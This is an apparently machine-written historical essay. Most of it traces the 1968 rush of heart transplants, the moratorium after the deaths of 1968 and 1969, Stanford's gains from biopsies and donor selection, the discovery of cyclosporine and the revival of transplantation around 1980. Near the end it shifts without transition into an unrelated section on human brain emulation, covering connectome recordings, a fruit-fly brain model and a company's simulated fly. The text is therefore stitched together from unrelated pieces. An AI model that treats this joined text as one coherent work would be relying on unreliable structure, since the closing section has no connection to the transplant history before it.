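The Board on Medicine of the US National Academy of Sciences held its first formal meeting less than three weeks before Barnard operated on Washkansky. Its first public statement, on 28 February 1968, was about heart transplants (Berkowitz, Schultz and DeStefano, *A History of the National Academy of Medicine*, 2023). The board classed the operation as a scientific experiment and said that doctors should not yet regard it as an accepted treatment, "even as a heroic one". It wanted only hospitals with the full range of expertise, including immunologists as well as experienced surgeons, to attempt a transplant, and it wanted them to keep careful long-term records of their patients.

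Almost every major American newspaper covered the statement, and *The New York Times* reported that five of the six recent recipients had died. Francis Moore, a prominent Harvard surgeon, complained to the board's chairman, Walsh McDermott, that the board should have consulted people who had worked on these problems for almost twenty years. McDermott replied that the board was useful because it was disinterested. The experts Moore had in mind were largely transplant specialists, who had a stake in the answer.

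*Time* observed that Barnard already met the guidelines, as did the two American teams that had transplanted hearts. The board's advice therefore mattered mainly to newcomers, who were free to ignore it. Surgeons did 97 more transplants by the end of the year, most of them at hospitals that had not done one before the board's statement.

Some cardiologists wanted more than guidelines. At a meeting of the American College of Cardiology in San Francisco, its new president, George Burch, joined Eliot Corday and Simon Dack in calling for a pause of at least three months. Asked whether he would observe it, Barnard answered, "No, I would not." He said other surgeons could pause if they wished, but a doctor had to do everything possible to save life, or at least to relieve suffering. Walton Lillehei, who had taught Barnard in Minnesota, said many of the critics were frustrated by their own inability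 to create.

Barnard had refused a three-month pause, and he expected to do his next transplant within about a month, once Blaiberg had gone home and freed the sterile rooms. For whatever reason, he did not operate again until September, eight months after Blaiberg's transplant.

A three-month pause would probably have settled little even if everyone had observed it. It would have ended in about June and delayed perhaps a dozen operations. Blaiberg was the only one of the six recipients still alive, and he went home in March. Watching him for three months might well have made the operation look better than it was.

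Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota proposed a presidential commission to study and evaluate medical research. Some surgeons imagined a much more intrusive body that would rule on every transplant and certify the donor's death before they could operate. Owen Wangensteen, another of Barnard's teachers, told a Senate subcommittee that the commission was unnecessary. Researchers with federal money already needed a committee's approval before trying a new operation on patients.

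Barnard testified beside him. Senator Abraham Ribicoff was uneasy about letting doctors make all the decisions on very expensive operations that the public paid for. Barnard replied that the public also paid for wars, but generals made the decisions. The audience applauded, but the comparison was poor because elected politicians decide whether to fight a war, and Mondale's commission would have dealt with similarly broad questions.

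Barnard, who had already won the race to be first, also called the idea of a commission an insult to American doctors. He predicted that if the country set one up, its surgeons would soon fall too far behind him to catch up. But he had little lead on rejection, which was killing patients, because he had learned much of what he knew about it from the Americans. Congress did not create the commission during the rush.

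### How the numbers fell

The sociologist Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, a biologist and historian of science, began studying American transplant centres in 1968. They later divided the first three years of heart transplantation into four periods, the first of which was 1968, when they counted 105 operations. Fox (1980) recalled in *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty* that the monthly number took a "sudden, deep plunge" at the end of that year and then levelled off. The fall looks more gradual in the Russian historians' figures, where the monthly average halves in early 1969 and drops again after May.

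The second period began in January 1969, when the Montreal Heart Institute suspended its programme. Pierre Grondin's team at the institute had transplanted nine hearts between 31 May and 29 November 1968. The last of the nine patients lived until mid-March, so the institute decided before it knew how his case would end.

All nine had died by June, when Grondin hosted the world symposium in Montreal. In its proceedings, *La transplantation cardiaque*, he and his colleague Gilles Lepage wrote that they would now accept no more than two mismatched antigens between donor and recipient. They also considered it essential to find a test that showed whether antilymphocyte globulin was working, so that doctors could cut the steroids quickly, but more practice in the operating room would not produce such a test.

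By then many surgeons had become more cautious, and Fox and Swazey treat the spring and summer of 1969 as a third period, with a "guarded outlook". In May Cooley's team reported on 18 transplants in 17 patients and concluded that only further trials could determine what part the operation should play in treating severe heart failure. A year earlier Cooley had expected the operation to become routine. Charles Dubost and J.-P. Cachera, in Paris, reported two survivors in good condition after 17 and 10 months, but then had to add a footnote saying that one had died.

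The surgeons in Montreal had not given up on the operation, and Dubost agreed to organise a third symposium in Paris in 1970. But the slowdown continued through that year, Fox and Swazey's fourth period. According to Masarone and colleagues, only ten centres were still transplanting hearts, and at least one medical bulletin asked what had happened to the operation. Several surgeons predicted a renaissance in the fourth year, but surgeons performed only 17 transplants in 1971, the same number as in 1970.

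In his foreword to the Montreal proceedings, Yves Morin found it curious that more than forty teams had thrown themselves into such difficult and risky work at the same time. He wrote that they had then also stopped at the same time, apparently for good. A few teams never stopped, but he was right that the timing needed explaining.

### The idea of a clinical moratorium

Fox and Swazey called what had happened a clinical moratorium, which they defined as a temporary halt or marked slowdown in the use of a still experimental treatment on patients. Such a moratorium could last for weeks or years.

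They thought such halts recurred in medical innovation, and in 1970 they published a detailed study of an earlier one. In the 1920s a few surgeons had tried to open mitral valves that disease had narrowed. The mitral valve lies between the left atrium and left ventricle, and a badly narrowed one holds back blood returning from the lungs. The first patient, a girl in Boston, lived for more than four years after her 1923 operation. Most of the others died soon after surgery, and surgeons gave up the operation until the late 1940s.

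Fox wrote that a moratorium is most likely in the "black years" of a new treatment, when doctors do not yet understand it well and so many patients die that the risks seem to outweigh any benefit. The pressure to stop can come from the doctors doing the work, their colleagues or hospital, or patients and families. The halt may come through an official decision, as in Montreal, or through a shared feeling that going on has become unbearable.

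This describes what happened in 1969 well, but it does not explain the timing. Most of these conditions were already present in February 1968. Five of six recipients had died, nobody understood rejection well, and eminent cardiologists were publicly asking for a halt. Yet surgeons did more transplants over the following months.

The artificial heart later showed that outside pressure on a new treatment need not match its death rate. Swazey, Watkins and Fox (1986) noted in *Assessing the Artificial Heart* that the early implants had results much like those of many other new treatments first tried on desperately ill people. Regulators nevertheless supervised the permanent implants unusually closely, and federal studies and hearings had examined the device for twenty years.

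The definition covers a slowdown as well as a complete stop, which made it hard to say when the moratorium on heart transplants had begun. Doctors argued for much of the first three years about whether one was under way.

### Why the teams stopped

In February 1968 a surgeon could still put five deaths down to bad luck or inexperience, but a year later that was much harder. Surgeons had transplanted 79 hearts between July and December 1968. Going by the registry's survival figures, about 55 of those patients would have died within three months. Most of the bad news therefore reached all the teams at about the same time, between the autumn of 1968 and the end of March 1969, so forty teams could stop together without having agreed to.

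Cooley said he stopped because of the deaths. In *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges*, a panel discussion among Cooley, Fung and colleagues forty years later, he recalled that the early results had impressed his team, but that discouraging news emerged after 15 or 20 operations and his group then "declared a moratorium". He did not mention that his cardiologist, James Nora, had been begging him to stop.

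The causes of death also mattered. The liver surgeon Thomas Starzl told the same panel about Ernest Codman, an early twentieth-century Boston surgeon who wanted hospitals to classify every failure as an error of diagnosis, judgement, technique or management, and to blame the disease only if none of these applied. Starzl thought the failures of transplantation belonged in that last category. If he was right, a surgeon could do ten more transplants perfectly and still lose most of the patients. His view is a little too kind to the surgeons of 1968, since some of their patients died of bleeding or received damaged hearts, but it helps explain why teams with excellent technique also lost confidence.

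Most teams had done very few transplants and never had to make a formal decision to stop. A hospital whose only recipient had died could stop by not looking for another candidate. Larger programmes had more to give up, and their decisions had more effect on the total. Cooley's team and the Montreal Heart Institute had together done 29 of the world's 134 transplants by June 1969.

Other doctors' disapproval was probably a weaker cause, because it was already strong before the busiest months. In May 1968 the Australian surgeon Harry Windsor warned that anyone planning a transplant should make sure that "the flame of ambition and the possibility of renown" were not influencing him. According to *Crossing the Rubicon*, Windsor performed Australia's first heart transplant later that year. The British transplant surgeon Roy Calne admired Barnard's operation but called the publicity around it "nauseating".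 Neither man's criticism stopped the rush, but sceptics had much better evidence as the deaths mounted. Heart surgeons also relied on cardiologists to refer patients, so a cardiologist who had lost faith in the operation could end a small programme without any public dispute.

The Montreal institute is the clearest case of a hospital deciding to stop. It ended its whole transplant programme, whereas review committees at other hospitals had considered whether a particular patient was ill enough for a transplant.

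A shortage of donors is a less convincing general cause. Publicity may have made some families unwilling to donate hearts, as Morin believed it had with kidneys. But the Harvard committee published its criteria for brain death in August 1968, and more surgeons came to accept donors whose hearts were still beating. That should have made hearts easier to get just before the number of transplants fell.

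Cost seems to have done more to prolong the halt than to start it. In 1980 the trustees of Massachusetts General Hospital, in Boston, refused to allow heart transplants because the operations would use too many resources for too few patients. Campbell reported in *The Transplant Freeze* that the trustees had spent ten months debating a proposal for six transplants a year. In *MGH Prohibits Transplant of Human Hearts*, Wall quoted a hospital official who cited an estimate that each transplant would displace eight routine operations. Six transplants a year would then have displaced 48 operations, less than 5% of the more than 1,000 open-heart operations the hospital performed annually. Ribicoff had raised the expense in 1968, but neither Cooley nor the Montreal surgeons gave it as a reason for stopping.

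### Did the American Medical Association ask for a halt?

Masarone and colleagues write that the American Medical Association recommended a moratorium in 1970, and that most major centres then abandoned their programmes. The dates do not support the second claim. The monthly number of transplants had fallen by more than four-fifths before 1970, and Montreal had suspended its programme a year earlier.

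It is also doubtful that the association made such a recommendation. *The Ethics of Organ Transplantation* (Jonsen 2012), a short history in the association's own ethics journal, says that the surgeons "voluntarily ceased" and mentions no request from the association. Fox, who was studying transplant centres at the time, wrote only that a moratorium "was said to have been called". That would be a strange way to describe a public recommendation from the country's largest medical association. Cooley remembered his group and others declaring their own moratorium. The association may have issued a cautious statement that later writers misreported as a call to stop, but the halt had begun without it.

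The American proposals from early 1968 were much more limited. The Board on Medicine wanted to restrict who did the operation, and even the cardiologists who called for a pause asked for a minimum of only three months. Burch was president of his college, but *Time* attributed the call to him and two colleagues, not to the college.

Jonsen calls the pause "a genuine ethical action" by surgeons who wanted to be sure that the operation helped patients. That description fits Montreal fairly well but Cooley less well, since he continued after a close colleague had asked him to stop. It also does little to explain why a team that lost its only patient never tried again. The restraint came late, too. By Jonsen's figures, only 10 of 160 recipients were alive in June 1970.

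### Britain

Among Western countries, Britain's halt looks the most official. Park and English (2023) write in *Follow Your Heart* that "a moratorium was imposed" after the failures of 1968, and call it a national ban. But no such ban can have been fully in force by May 1969, when surgeons at Guy's Hospital in London did the country's third heart transplant.

That operation caused an outcry about the donor, Margaret Sinsbury. *Considering Death* (2014), a history of the case, describes newspaper headlines on 29 May saying that doctors had "switched off" her heart. Many people already feared that surgeons were taking organs from patients who were still alive, or whose deaths doctors had caused. In September 1968 Geoffrey Spencer, an intensive care specialist at another London hospital, had publicly likened transplant surgeons to vultures. *Crossing the Rubicon* summarises the historian Ayesha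 Nathoo's argument that some surgeons had made the distrust worse by seeking publicity. They told reporters when they were ready to operate and gave press conferences afterwards, although the profession expected doctors to protect their patients' privacy and not to advertise themselves.

In July 1969, after months of talks between medical leaders and government officials, the British Medical Association received a report on organ donors. The report called it completely unethical to rush dying patients to another hospital for their organs. The New Zealand Press Association's *Transplant Donors* reported that doctors who did so would face expulsion from the British Medical Association.

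The threat of expulsion made this measure stronger than the American guidelines, but it did not forbid heart transplants. A hospital could still use a donor who died in its own wards. Its surgeons would have had to wait until a suitable donor and recipient were in the same building, which would have made an already rare operation harder to arrange. Official pressure and fear about donors therefore probably mattered more in Britain than in the United States. The British pause lasted until 1979, when the surgeon Terence English ended it.

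### The centres that carried on

*History of Heart Transplantation* lists four centres that kept their programmes through the 1970s: Stanford, Richmond under Lower, the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris under Christian Cabrol, and Groote Schuur in Cape Town under Barnard's brother Marius. Cooley recalled that only Stanford continued, and Jonsen names it as the only major centre left. The longer list is probably nearer the truth, because Stanford performed only 15 of the world's 27 heart transplants in 1974. The ten centres still active in 1970 must have included several that soon stopped, since together they performed just 17 operations that year.

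The teams at Stanford, Richmond and Cape Town had all worked on the operation before December 1967. Shumway and Lower had begun their research with dogs in the 1950s, and transplanting hearts in patients was one stage of it. They could keep working on rejection in the laboratory between patients. Stanford also had better results than most, and its doctors believed their records showed a benefit. Jonsen writes that Shumway's team nevertheless proceeded very cautiously.

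Barnard defended his programme after Blaiberg died in August 1969. He told reporters that his five patients had lived for a total of 1,101 days after their transplants, an average of 220. *Time* printed the figures under the heading "600% Improvement", which referred to Barnard's comparison of his patients with people whom Cape Town and Stanford had accepted for transplants but who never received a heart. The comparison had the same immortal time bias as the early Stanford studies, and Blaiberg alone accounted for 594 of the 1,101 days. But two of Barnard's other patients were doing well enough that summer to give him some reason to continue.

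Cabrol had less encouragement from his own results. His first patient had lived for only 53 hours.

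## What brought heart transplantation back, and had the rush helped?

Heart transplantation began to return before any heart programme was using cyclosporine, the drug many surgeons credit with its revival. Hospitals in England, Arizona and Pittsburgh began or resumed heart transplants in 1979 and 1980, largely because results at Stanford had improved. In a panel discussion that he and colleagues published in 2008, Denton Cooley said that cyclosporine's use with kidney patients had "reinvigorated" his team and others in the early 1980s.

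### Stanford's results before cyclosporine

Surgeons transplanted 263 human hearts between December 1967 and about the end of 1974. Stanford did 82 of these operations and reported one-year survival of 48% for the whole series. Three years later the world total had passed 350 and Stanford's had reached 140, so Stanford had done about two thirds of the transplants in those three years.

Later patients did much better than earlier ones. The periods in this table overlap because the hospital reported its results in different groupings:

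| Stanford patients | Number | Alive after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | about 9 | 22% |
| January 1968 to January 1971 | 29 | 37% |
| 1968 to 1973 | 66 | 44% |
| 1974 to April 1981 | 140 | 63% |
| December 1980 to early 1984, on cyclosporine | 92 | 82% |

The 1968 figure probably represents two patients out of nine, so the larger groups are a better basis for comparison. One-year survival was 19 percentage points higher among patients from 1974 to 1981, almost none of whom received cyclosporine, than among those from 1968 to 1973. It rose another 19 points with the drug.

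Most of the earlier gain came in the first three months after surgery, as survival over that period rose from 59% to 80%. One reason was that doctors could now examine the heart muscle itself. *Heart Transplant Rejection* (Farcas, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes how a heart biopsy works. A doctor uses X-rays to guide a bioptome, a long instrument with tiny jaws, through a vein in the neck into the right ventricle. The doctor closes the jaws on the wall between the ventricles and pulls out a fragment of muscle. The doctor takes three to five of these samples, and a pathologist checks them for invading white blood cells and dying muscle.

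Two Japanese doctors, Sakakibara and Konno, had introduced a bioptome in 1962. At Stanford, the visiting surgeon Philip Caves helped develop a flexible one that doctors could use repeatedly on the same patient. Stanford Medicine's *What happened next* dates the first biopsy of a transplant patient to 1972. Caves published the method in 1973, and it became routine at Stanford the following year. The equipment was simple. In *History of Heart Transplantation*, Stolf recalls buying a bioptome in 1977 from its maker, Schultz, who built them in his garage.

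Before biopsies were available, doctors had inferred rejection from indirect signs. A biopsy might have kept Washkansky's doctors from treating him for a rejection attack that was not happening. Doctors could also use biopsies to see when a real attack was over, so that they could reduce the steroids.

Stanford also replaced the horse globulin used in 1968 with a similar preparation from rabbits, called antithymocyte globulin, and measured how long it lasted in the blood of 30 patients. In 20 of them, its half-life averaged less than two days, and 59% of these patients survived at least a year. In the other ten, it lasted about seven times as long. Those ten had half as many episodes of rejection, and 80% survived at least a year. Longer exposure to the globulin may have protected them, but patients who cleared it slowly may also have had weaker immune systems to begin with.

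The programme also became more selective. It generally took patients under 55, and its doctors learned to recognise those whose lungs or other organs made survival unlikely. Survival may therefore have improved because Stanford was operating on healthier people. But Hunt and colleagues reported that 38 of 40 patients whom Stanford had selected, but never found a heart for, died within six months. Immortal time bias affects this comparison, as it did the earlier ones. Even so, 58% of the patients who received hearts from late 1973 onwards lived for three years. If the operation was ineffective, the doctors must have been badly wrong about how ill most of these people were.

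From 1977 the team also collected hearts from other hospitals, so the donor and recipient no longer had to be in the same building. *Distant Heart Procurement for Transplantation Surgery* (Watson, Reitz and colleagues, 1979) compared 19 of these hearts with 20 removed at Stanford. The distant hearts went without blood for about two and a half hours on average, compared with less than one hour for the local hearts, but their recipients died no more often.

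All these changes overlapped, and Stanford did not test them against one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Together they brought survival up to the level of kidney transplants from unrelated donors by 1978. Infection was the main remaining problem. By 1975 doctors at Stanford could reverse 95% of acute rejection attacks, and of the 131 recipients who had died by April 1981, infection had killed 76 and acute rejection 24.

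### Starting again in Britain and America

Park and English date Britain's formal moratorium to 1973, four years after the country's most recent heart transplant. George Godber, the government's chief medical officer, declared it just as Terence English was starting work as a heart surgeon at Papworth Hospital, near Cambridge. In Transplant and Life's *Sir Terence English*, English said the decision was understandable after the disastrous results of 1968 to 1970. But he had recently visited Caves at Stanford and met recipients who seemed to be doing very well.

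English spent the next few years studying how to preserve donor hearts. In 1976 Britain's medical royal colleges agreed on how to diagnose brain death, which made it easier to take a heart while it was still beating. Two years later English presented his plans to the health department's transplant panel. According to Royal Papworth Hospital (2019), the chief medical officer wrote back that there would be no money for a programme and that he did not want any "one-off" transplants. English then persuaded the local health authority to let him use Papworth's facilities for two operations.

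English's first heart transplant took place on 14 January 1979. While he was at another hospital removing the donor's heart, his anaesthetist telephoned to say that the recipient's own heart had stopped. The team had revived the man but could not tell whether his brain was damaged. English went ahead, and the new heart worked well, but the patient had suffered brain damage and died after 17 days. Roy Calne, the transplant surgeon who had once called the publicity around Barnard nauseating, said English had set back heart transplantation in Britain by five years.

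English did his second transplant that August. The patient, Keith Castle, was a 52-year-old builder who smoked and had diseased arteries and an ulcer. By Papworth's own account he was not an ideal candidate, but he lived for more than five years and became famous. The British revival depended heavily on his survival, because the programme would probably have ended if he too had died early.

The government changed its position in March 1980. Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament, shows the minister Patrick Jenkin approving Papworth's programme on the grounds that several foreign centres now had survival rates comparable with those for kidneys. He accepted advice that a hospital should transplant hearts only as part of a planned programme of at least eight operations a year. That rule would have excluded all but a few of the 1968 teams. Jenkin also expected health authorities not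 to give priority to programmes elsewhere while Papworth's was being assessed. Most of the initial money came from a local millionaire's charity, and secure public funding came only after a study of costs and benefits.

The trustees of Massachusetts General Hospital made the opposite decision in the same year and refused to allow heart transplants. At the time, Campbell reported that 65% of Stanford's recipients were living for a year. Surgeons in Arizona, who had started ten months earlier, said they had needed little new equipment and had not taken resources from other patients. Alexander Leaf, a Harvard physician who had originally supported the Boston proposal, now agreed with the trustees and wanted more research on whether the operation worked and was worth its cost.

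Such doubts were partly reasonable because Stanford was one hospital with unusually long experience, and nobody knew whether others could match it. But one of the best hospitals in the country refused in 1980 after seeing more than a hundred patients treated, whereas hospitals in 1968 had started after seeing one or two do well. The trustees worried mainly about resources, which had become a stronger objection than the death rate.

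Surgeons in Pittsburgh resumed heart transplants in June 1980, influenced by Stanford's continuing improvement, according to *Cardiac Transplantation with Cyclosporin A and Prednisone* (Griffith, Hardesty and colleagues, 1982). They did not get cyclosporine until early 1981.

### Where cyclosporine came from

Sandoz, a drug company in Basel, discovered the drug's effect on the immune system. It had set up an immunology laboratory in 1966, the year before Barnard's first transplant. Some medical reviews name the wrong discoverer. *Cardiac Transplantation* says that Shumway made the discovery in 1978, and Farcas and colleagues credit Calne.

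*History of the discovery of cyclosporin and of its early pharmacological development* (Borel, 2002) describes the test Sandoz used to find cyclosporin. Researchers injected mice with sheep's red blood cells and leukaemia cells, then gave them the test substance. If a mouse made few antibodies against the sheep cells, its immune system had been suppressed. If it lived longer than expected with leukaemia, the substance attacked dividing cells in general, as many cancer drugs do. Sandoz was looking for a substance that reduced the antibodies without affecting the leukaemia.

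Around the end of 1971, an extract from a fungus did this. A repeat test failed, and Borel later realised that the extract, which repels water, had not dissolved properly. His group eventually reproduced the result. The company's chemists isolated the active ingredient, cyclosporine.

Jean-François Borel usually gets the credit for discovering cyclosporin, but the pharmacologist Stähelin, who ran the wider research group, disputed this. In *The controversial early history of cyclosporin* (2001), Heusler and Pletscher examined Sandoz's records and concluded that Stähelin had contributed at least as much to the discovery, while Borel led much of the later work. They also found no document to support Borel's claim that managers had proposed abandoning the drug. Borel says that transplantation looked like a small and unattractive market, and that he and a few colleagues kept the project going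 by showing that the drug worked against arthritis in rats. The records do show that Sandoz had modest expectations, since in 1976 it forecast sales of only 25 million Swiss francs for 1989.

Cyclosporine blocks calcineurin, an enzyme that T cells use to start multiplying. T cells are among the white blood cells that direct an immune attack. When one meets a foreign protein, calcium rises inside it and switches on calcineurin, which activates a protein that enters the nucleus and turns on the gene for interleukin-2. The T cell releases interleukin-2, which binds to receptors on the cell's own surface and makes it multiply. With calcineurin blocked, the T cell recognises the graft but does not multiply to attack it. Azathioprine, by contrast, interferes with dividing cells of many kinds, including the bone marrow cells that produce the body's defences against bacteria.

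Calne's group in Cambridge learned of cyclosporin A from a lecture Borel gave in 1976, and tried it in pigs with transplanted hearts. *Prolonged survival of pig orthotopic heart grafts treated with cyclosporin A* (Calne, White and colleagues, 1978) reported that untreated pigs lived a median of six days. With the most effective dosing, the median was more than 68 days, and four of the six pigs were still alive.

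Calne began giving cyclosporine to kidney patients in June 1978, at a dose that dogs had tolerated. In people, that dose damaged the kidneys. He mistook the damage for rejection and added more immunosuppression, which led to infections and cancers of the immune system. Barnard had made much the same error with Washkansky. Calne then lowered the dose, and from late 1979 Thomas Starzl showed that a smaller amount worked well with steroids. English had refused Calne's advice to use cyclosporine at Papworth because its side effects were largely unknown, and on this evidence he was right to wait.

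### What the drug changed

Stanford began giving cyclosporine to heart recipients in December 1980, followed by Pittsburgh in March 1981, and Papworth and Cooley's institute in Houston in 1982. At Papworth, 80% of the next 45 patients lived for a year, according to Medical Xpress' *The Journal of Heart and Lung Transplantation* (2017).

Cyclosporine probably helped mainly by letting doctors control rejection without causing so many infections. Stanford later found that infection had killed 25% of its earlier patients within a year, but only 8% of those on cyclosporine. Deaths from rejection fell from 8% to 5%, which could be due to chance. These figures imply better survival before cyclosporine than the hospital had reported at the time, so the exact size of the fall in deaths from infection is uncertain.

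All these comparisons are between later patients and earlier ones, and surgeons were still improving in other ways. Starzl told Cooley's panel that randomised trials of cyclosporine, mostly in Europe, had found little difference in survival from azathioprine. He thought the trials had misled people, and said that randomised trials had done nothing but confuse transplantation. But the heart results leave some doubt about how much of the gain came from the drug alone. In Pittsburgh's first 21 patients on cyclosporine, estimated survival at six months was 66%, no better than Stanford's one-year figure without it.

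Surgeons using cyclosporine also relied on the earlier advances. Griffith and colleagues found that the electrocardiogram did not reliably reveal rejection in patients taking the drug, so they depended on biopsies. They brought 13 of their donor hearts from other cities. Cyclosporine often damaged the kidneys, and 11 of the 13 patients who went home developed high blood pressure.

Dandel (2022), in *Transplantation versus Long-Term Left- or Bi-Ventricular Assist Device Implantation*, argues that Stanford's progress in the 1970s was not enough to make heart transplantation reliable, which required major improvements in both immunosuppression and the detection of rejection. Transplant counts support this for hospitals in general. In 1980 American surgeons were still transplanting only about 40 hearts a year, mostly at Stanford. The annual number then rose rapidly, and by 2017 surgeons worldwide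 were doing more than 5,000. Stanford's results persuaded a few hospitals to try again, and cyclosporine made good results possible at many more.

### What would have been lost without the rush?

Barnard's first operations showed that a transplanted heart could support a person, and Blaiberg's recovery showed that a patient could go home with one. Cooley defended the timing on these grounds, telling the panel that surgeons "never really know until it reaches the clinical level" whether something that works in animals will work in people. But this justifies the first few transplants better than the next hundred. Blaiberg had left hospital by mid-March 1968, before most of the teams had operated on anyone. Before Barnard operated, Shumway had also announced that he was ready, so Stanford would almost certainly have begun its programme anyway.

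Yves Morin thought these mostly unplanned cases had produced little solid knowledge, but in his foreword to *La transplantation cardiaque* he also listed some gains. For the first time, doctors had observed human hearts working without nerves, and they had described the course of rejection fairly well. He was most fascinated by the unexpected coronary disease in patients who had survived early rejection, and he hoped it might also help explain ordinary heart disease.

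That discovery is the best scientific case for the rush. But Lower had already seen the disease in dogs, and doctors could learn about it in people only from recipients who lived long enough to develop it. Most teams in 1968 had no patient who survived a year. Stanford had the most long-term survivors. Its doctors followed 85 patients who had survived a year, X-rayed their coronary arteries annually, and found disease in 21 of them.

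At Cooley's panel, the surgeon John Fung argued more broadly that if transplantation had advanced "in a very stepwise manner", the field would probably "not be even a tenth as far along". He was speaking of transplantation as a whole, not defending the events of 1968. His example was the liver, where almost every recipient in the late 1960s and early 1970s died. His argument is a good reason for a committed team to continue through years of failure, as Starzl did with livers and Shumway did with hearts, but a much weaker one for forty other teams to do one or two operations each and then stop.

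The rush may have sped up acceptance of brain death, which heart surgeons needed, but the Harvard committee had started work before most of the year's transplants. In Britain the publicity did harm. Park and English write that donations of hearts and kidneys fell sharply there after Ross's operations, and that the reputation of those operations still counted against English when he asked for money a decade later.

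The rush did not lead to cyclosporine either. Sandoz was already looking for immunosuppressive drugs before the first human heart transplant, and its researchers had trouble interesting managers in transplantation at all. The market might have looked larger if heart transplantation had been thriving at dozens of hospitals, but surgeons were doing fewer than two a month by the time the fungus extract containing cyclosporine reached Borel's laboratory.

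The history of transplanting the heart and lungs together offers a rough comparison for how heart transplantation might have developed without the rush. According to *Heart-lung transplantation*, a set of historical notes, Cooley, Lillehei and Barnard each tried the operation once between 1968 and 1971. None of the patients survived for more than a few weeks, and no rush followed. Bruce Reitz and his colleagues at Stanford worked on the technique in monkeys, adding cyclosporine towards the end, and transplanted a heart and lungs into their first patient in March 1981. Over the next three years they counted 13 successes in 19 recipients. Unlike the surgeons of 1968, they had thirteen years of practice in looking after people with transplanted hearts to draw on, almost all of it from Stanford's own patients.

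## How close is a human brain emulation, and who could attempt one?

Nobody has yet produced a validated emulation of any animal's brain, and most published forecasts put a human one in the 2040s or later. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain, but they know much less about what its neurons do while the fly is alive. They have neither a complete wiring map of the human brain nor anything close to complete recordings of its activity.

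### Recordings of living brains

A connectome maps a brain's wiring but doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or how quickly each responds, so modellers need recordings from living brains to set those values. A team can take years to slice and scan a preserved brain, but a recording has to capture all the neurons at once in an animal that is awake and preferably moving.

Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment in any species that had followed more than 90% of a brain's neurons individually at the same time. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain.

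These recordings are also coarse. Most use calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope. It typically captures 1 to 30 images a second, too few to show each time a neuron fires. Sessions last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still. Researchers have even less data on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave.

The human brain is far beyond these methods. Schons calculates that sampling all 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second. The best optical recordings sample a million cells 20 times a second, producing about 20 million measurements a second, nearly a million times too few. Doctors can record individual neurons in people only during medical treatment, and only in tiny areas.

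Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep complete recordings of mammal brains out of reach for the foreseeable future. Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules in dead tissue. Nobody can do this reliably yet. The plan is to learn the rules in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then apply those rules to larger brains.

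The whole project depends on that step, and rules learned in flies may not be enough for people. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that fly brains are very alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of how the mammalian cortex works. A rule that works for flies could miss much of what makes one person's brain different from another's.

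Scientists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986 but still cannot emulate the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. Schons attributes the failure to poor recordings, because a crawling worm twists too much for a microscope to follow. Both explanations imply that emulating a human brain would require some way to learn how its neurons behave, in addition to a connectome.

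### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The most successful model of a whole brain so far is of a fruit fly brain. In 2024 a large consortium finished mapping the brain of an adult female fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Correcting the tracing software's mistakes took 33 person-years. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model.

They used a very simple kind of artificial neuron. It adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses that charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Every neuron had the same settings. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was:

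w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of synapses the map shows between the two neurons, and s_j is +1 if neuron j excites its targets or −1 if it inhibits them. W is a single constant for the whole brain and the only number the team had to fit. They set it so that strongly activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

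To check the model, the team activated its taste neurons, or the neurons that sense touch on the antennae, and noted which other neurons responded. They compared the results with experiments in which researchers had imaged neurons in real flies, silenced them, or switched them on with light. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct.

That score is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number, but the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming. The model's neurons fired only when stimulated, so most of the brain stayed silent during a test. The model also left out most effects of neuromodulators and the direct electrical links between some neurons. Its synapses never changed, so it could not learn. A human emulation with the same limitation could not form lasting memories.

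### Eon's fly and the male fly map

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

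The company's technical account was more modest. In Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team explained that it had joined Shiu's brain model to a simulated body and a model of the fly's visual system, all of which researchers had already published. The simulation repeats the same steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
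2. The brain model calculates how that activity spreads.
3. The software reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "forward" or "groom".
4. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model therefore controls when the body walks, but not how its six legs move. Eon's engineers set the links between brain and body partly by hand. They acknowledged that the visual activity had little effect on behaviour, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

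Critics objected that the video showed almost nothing about whether the brain model was any good. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that Eon could have replaced the connectome with a few rules, such as grooming when there is dust and feeding when there is sugar, and the video would have looked much the same. In a more direct test, described in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, University of Washington researchers trained a system that used a worm's connectome to make a similar fly body walk.

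The worm experiment shows that a walking fly is weak evidence of a working fly brain. It does not prove that Eon's brain model contributed nothing, because the Washington team trained the link between brain and body to produce walking. Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Eon had not published enough detail for others to compare its model with a randomly wired one.

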